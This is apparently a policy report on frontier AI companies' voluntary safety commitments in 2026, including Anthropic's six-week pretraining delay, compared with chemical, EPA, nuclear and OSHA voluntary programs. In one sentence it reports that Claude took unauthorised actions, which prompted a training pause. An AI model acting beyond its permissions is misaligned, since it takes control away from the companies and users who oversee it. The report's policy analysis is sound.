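Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it.

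Both leading American developers had slowed down earlier in the year, but only after something went wrong. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kahn (2026). It has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses of models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

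According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited these pauses to a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

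In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by six weeks, to January. No known promise required the delay, since nine months earlier the company had given up its commitment to pause alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from new capabilities to work such as alignment (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

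Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in their model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect could be this small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can improve existing models and develop better training methods in the meantime, so the new model may learn faster once its delayed training begins.

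If Anthropic uses the extra weeks to prevent a theft of the weights or catch a flaw in the model's alignment, it will have reduced risk in a way the forecast does not measure, even if the model arrives almost on schedule. Weight security was the weakest area in the 2025 study, so it is encouraging that a company would postpone its main project to work on it. Outsiders can judge the benefit only if Anthropic shows what it improved.

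Sceptics have other explanations. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing" by a company that had just finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. The motive may also have been political, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and Amodei published his proposals for AI legislation in the same essay (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Karpf (2026) had already observed in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's worries did not extend to delaying Anthropic's stock market listing.

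Investors apparently did not see the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or expected better security to pay off.

In the same essay, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The promise is specific, but the company calls it an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on that group's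 forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. By these estimates, though, the wait would slow AI considerably more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it for every model.

### Which promises companies kept

Companies most often kept promises to publish or join something. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments described their models' capabilities and joined a forum, and most of the original Seoul signatories published a safety policy. Companies did much worse on promises to secure model weights, reward outsiders for reporting flaws and share information with governments. Four leading developers weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

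The ease of keeping a promise explains much of this pattern. A large company can publish a document at little expense, while a pause could let a competitor take the lead. But ease alone does not explain why Google published its report late, or why companies scored only 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since companies of this size can easily afford such rewards. The benefit to the company also seems to matter. A description of a model's abilities attracts customers, whereas a report on its dangers, or an outsider's discovery of a serious flaw, may put them off. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also fits this explanation, since releasing an unreliable agent could have hurt the company more than holding it back.

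Specific wording does not by itself make companies keep their promises. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for the vague promise to advance AI safety research, partly because almost any research satisfies it, but at most two got the point for the far more specific promise of an insider-threat program. The Seoul deadline suggests that a date helps when the task is easy and anyone can see whether a company has done it. Anthropic's old promise to pause was also fairly specific, but the company still rewrote it.

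The effect of outside checking is the hardest to judge, because these promises had so little of it. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. The 2025 study is only weak evidence that checking helps. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with government testing agreements, had the highest scores, but one of their points was for the agreements, and more careful companies may be more willing to let testers in. Government testers did get both companies to fix particular flaws, so checking can work on a small scale.

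Anthropic has since gone further and begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compared such monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited by a company cannot. He is right about the penalties, but evaluators who are allowed to publish their findings can still embarrass a company, and the employees' letter and the reaction to the summer's incidents suggest that AI companies care about embarrassment. The evaluators' influence will therefore depend heavily on whether they can publish findings Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

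## Results of voluntary programs in other American industries

The record of AI companies' promises covers little more than three years and includes almost no comparison groups. Other American industries have run voluntary safety and pollution-control programs for decades. For two of these programs, researchers have yearly figures on companies that joined and companies that did not.

### Why members differ from non-members

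Companies choose whether to join a voluntary program, so members may differ from non-members before the program has any effect. This is called selection bias. If members cut their pollution by 40% and other companies cut theirs by 20%, the program may have caused the difference, or the members may have already ordered cleaner equipment and joined to get credit for it. Selection bias can also hide a program's benefits if companies with bad records join for protection.

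Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes three ways to judge a program's results: against an earlier year, against what companies would have done without the program, and against what a law would have achieved. The first is the easiest, but it usually overstates the program's effect because companies also cut pollution to save money or comply with other rules. The third would be the most useful to a legislature but is the hardest. Most of the research below attempts the second comparison.

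Researchers try to correct for selection by adjusting for companies' size and earlier pollution, by comparing each company with itself over time, or by modelling the decision to join. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih point out in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that evaluation is difficult without a randomised experiment. Matisoff (2015) warns in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs* that corrections can also remove part of a program's real effect. For example, if a program works by persuading companies to hire environmental managers, a study that adjusts for having such a manager will miss the benefit.

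### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the American public tended to blame the whole industry. The association made the program a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but, like NIST's frameworks, few numerical targets. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much.

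Members assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time of the first major study. One of its board members said the approach relied on persuasion, with no strong enforcement behind it.

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that the law requires factories to report. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic would count 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below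 the prediction.

In 1990, members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses, members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this second analysis could easily have missed a real effect, because it relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies by 1996.

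The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but that does not prove the program worked. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, some of the non-members' improvement was a benefit of the program, yet a comparison with non-members would count it against the program. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

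The industry replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. From 2005, every member also needed outside certification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

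Later data do not show that certification made much difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit. Companies may also have started preparing for certification before 2005, which would make the comparison less clear.

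Another possible explanation is that the certifiers checked the wrong thing. Harrison notes that audits in the Canadian version of Responsible Care examined whether a plant had all the parts of a management system, not how much it polluted. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similarly limited, because it covers how a company manages AI and doesn't measure how safe its AI systems are.

### The 33/50 program

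The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. A company could join by writing a letter and choosing its own goal. Participants received a certificate and public recognition, and faced no penalty for missing their goals or dropping out.

Of 10,167 eligible companies, 1,294 joined, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. EPA (1999) reported that releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early, and by 55% by 1995. Harrison's breakdown makes the result look much less impressive.

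| What the figure counts | Reduction by 1995 |
|---|---|
| All companies, compared with 1988 | 55% |
| All companies, compared with 1990, just before the program | 47% |
| Members' share of that 47% | 32% |
| The part of members' cuts that went beyond non-members' rate | 11% |

The last figure comes from comparing members with non-members. Between 1990 and 1995, members cut their releases by 55% and non-members by 36%. The members' additional 19-percentage-point reduction equals 11% of both groups' combined 1990 releases. Harrison concludes that the program's effect was probably below 11%, because the companies that joined may have been planning large cuts anyway. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) had already found that about 40% of the reductions reported by 1992 came before the program started.

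Regulation also explains part of the fall. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. They accounted for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995.

But the EPA found that releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by half between 1988 and 1995. In the year after the program ended, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by another 11%, while releases of other chemicals on the register barely changed. Either the program had lasting effects, or something else was driving the reductions from the start.

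The EPA could check the numerical targets pledged by 779 companies against the 1988 figures. About three-quarters (593) met or exceeded their targets. The other 186 had promised to cut their releases by about 52% in total but cut them by 14%, all of it before 1991.

Economists using more elaborate methods still disagree about how much the program reduced releases. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam 2008) studied 319 manufacturers and corrected for which companies chose to join. It estimated that joining cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the program's first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the figure below 19%.

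The estimate of 45% seems too high. In Innes and Sam's sample, members cut their releases by about 50% on average between 1991 and 1995, and non-members by 34%. If the program caused most of the members' cuts, members would have improved very little without it. Innes and Sam's data give this some support, because members had cut their releases by 18.5% before the program, compared with 35.5% for non-members. But in the EPA's figures for all eligible companies, members had cut by 20% before the program and non-members by 7%. The large effect may therefore be specific to the companies in the sample.

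Studies of individual plants also conflict. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had joined the 33/50 program. It found that plants' own commitments did not lead them to cut releases. The study is a good test of those commitments but a weaker test of the whole program, since a parent company could have kept its promise by making cuts at its other plants. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participating plants did cut their releases significantly faster than others.

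Innes and Sam also found that by 1995, members' plants had 26% to 37% fewer inspections than they would otherwise have had, depending on the model, and were 44% less likely to face enforcement action. The EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement. If inspectors did go easier on members, this gave companies a better reason to join than a certificate did, but it left the public with weaker oversight.

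### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, evaluate how well each plant is run. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decisions.

The reports are confidential, but chief executives must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those whose stations performed poorly have to answer for it, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors, but "less so" at two of its coal-fired units.

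INPO can take a problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a plant closing or executives being replaced, according to slides published by CSIS, the Washington think tank. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and it responded by demanding more accountability. INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The nuclear advocate Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. He adds that federal law in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another, so an accident at one costs them all money.

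INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study they cite, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

In a detailed case study, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That is plausible, but nobody can measure INPO's effect the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's, because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving no comparison group. INPO may deserve much of the credit for safer plants, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and plant staff gained experience.

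Universal membership may not last. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join.

### OSHA's program for exemplary workplaces

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. OSHA admits worksites with exemplary safety systems, revisits them periodically and reviews their annual self-evaluations. In return, members are exempt from the inspections that OSHA aims at workplaces with high injury rates. By 2009 the programs covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today.

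GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) called for better oversight. GAO looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reported that the program's files contained no record of staff action after the deaths. One site had seven serious violations, and some sites stayed in the program although they no longer qualified.

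Four years later, the Labor Department inspector general's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) still found OSHA's controls over the program insufficient. Some sites with injury rates above their industry's average had stayed in the program for up to six years, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient controls over Voluntary Protection Program*.

These reviews show that membership was not a reliable sign of a safe workplace, but they do not show that the program failed to prevent injuries. Deaths occurred at 30 of more than 2,200 sites, which may be a lower rate than at similar workplaces outside the program. Even a lower rate would be weak evidence that the program works, because OSHA is supposed to admit only sites that are already safe. The exemption is a more basic problem because a site that becomes dangerous after joining is less likely to be inspected.

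### Which features go with better results

| Feature | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO | OSHA's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable targets | No; companies set their own | Yes, national; companies chose their own pledges | Performance objectives and ratings | Injury rates compared with the industry's |
| Outside verification | None at first; required from 2005 | Little; companies reported their own emissions | Peer inspection on site | Visits by OSHA |
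| Publication | Emissions, under a separate law | Emissions, under a separate law | No; reports are confidential | Not central to the program |
| Expulsion or other sanctions | Expulsion possible, but unused in the 1990s | None | Pressure on executives, higher insurance costs | Removal possible, but unqualified sites stayed |
| Credible regulator | Not tied to the program | The EPA, but not to enforce pledges | The NRC, which can close a plant | OSHA, but with fewer inspections |
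| Harm shared when one member fails | Reputation | Little | Reputation and money | Little |
| Result | No measured gain over non-members | Disputed, from no effect to a large one | Reportedly very good, but no comparison group | Unknown; weak controls |

Of the four programs, INPO has the best reputation and the strongest combination of inspection, consequences and shared harm. This fits King and Lenox's view that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". But four programs are too few to separate the effects of six features, and whether INPO succeeded is a matter of judgement. Nuclear utilities might have become safer even with a weaker institute, because another accident could have ended their industry.

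Verification alone does not seem to be enough to make a voluntary program work. Outside certification brought no measurable improvement to Responsible Care, and OSHA visited the members of its program but let unqualified ones stay. A clear target is not enough either, as the missed 33/50 pledges show. INPO's record suggests that results need not be public if competitors, directors and insurers see them and can act on them.

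Selection bias also affects comparisons between industries. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Companies in such industries are under pressure to improve with or without a code.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

King and Lenox give three reasons why INPO may have worked better than Responsible Care: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. Only the first clearly applies to frontier AI. Six companies signed the Accord, compared with 27 INPO members by the NRC's count and about 160 companies in Responsible Care. A small group can monitor its members more easily, and each member has more to lose if the industry's reputation suffers. But newcomers can weaken AI self-regulation, just as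 nuclear startups may weaken INPO, and some of the strongest AI newcomers are in China.

The biggest difference between utilities and AI companies is competition. A utility usually gained nothing when a plant in another state shut down, so it lost little by sharing what it knew about safety. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google. An accident at one AI company could lead to a law that binds them all, but they have no shared insurance that makes each one pay when another has an accident.

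AI also changes much faster than nuclear power technology. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can apply lessons from one plant to another for years. A frontier model may have a successor within months, whereas INPO took about five years to establish its authority. A similar body for AI would have to inspect how companies test and monitor models, because its findings about any one model would soon be out of date.

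Risk is also harder to measure in AI than in the chemical industry. Economists studying the 33/50 program could count pounds of chemicals and still disagreed about its effect. Pounds can also mislead, because some chemicals are more toxic than others. Harrison and a colleague found that releases reported to Canada's pollution register fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but rose by 9% once they adjusted for toxicity. A count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way if small failures became less common and dangerous ones more common.

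The pollution studies also depended on a law that made members and non-members report the same data. There is no equivalent register for AI. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but there will probably be too few of these for a statistical comparison, and nearly all the leading American developers have joined some voluntary program. The estimates of Responsible Care's effect were imprecise, and researchers may therefore never be able to estimate the Accord's effect even that precisely.

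No federal agency licenses frontier models, so none can withdraw a licence. The export controls on Anthropic were harsh, but they did not enforce a safety standard. INPO could take a bad report to a regulator with the expertise to judge a reactor and the power to close it. An auditor under the Accord who finds a dangerous weakness can report it to the company's directors, but if they ignore it, the auditor has no such regulator to turn to.
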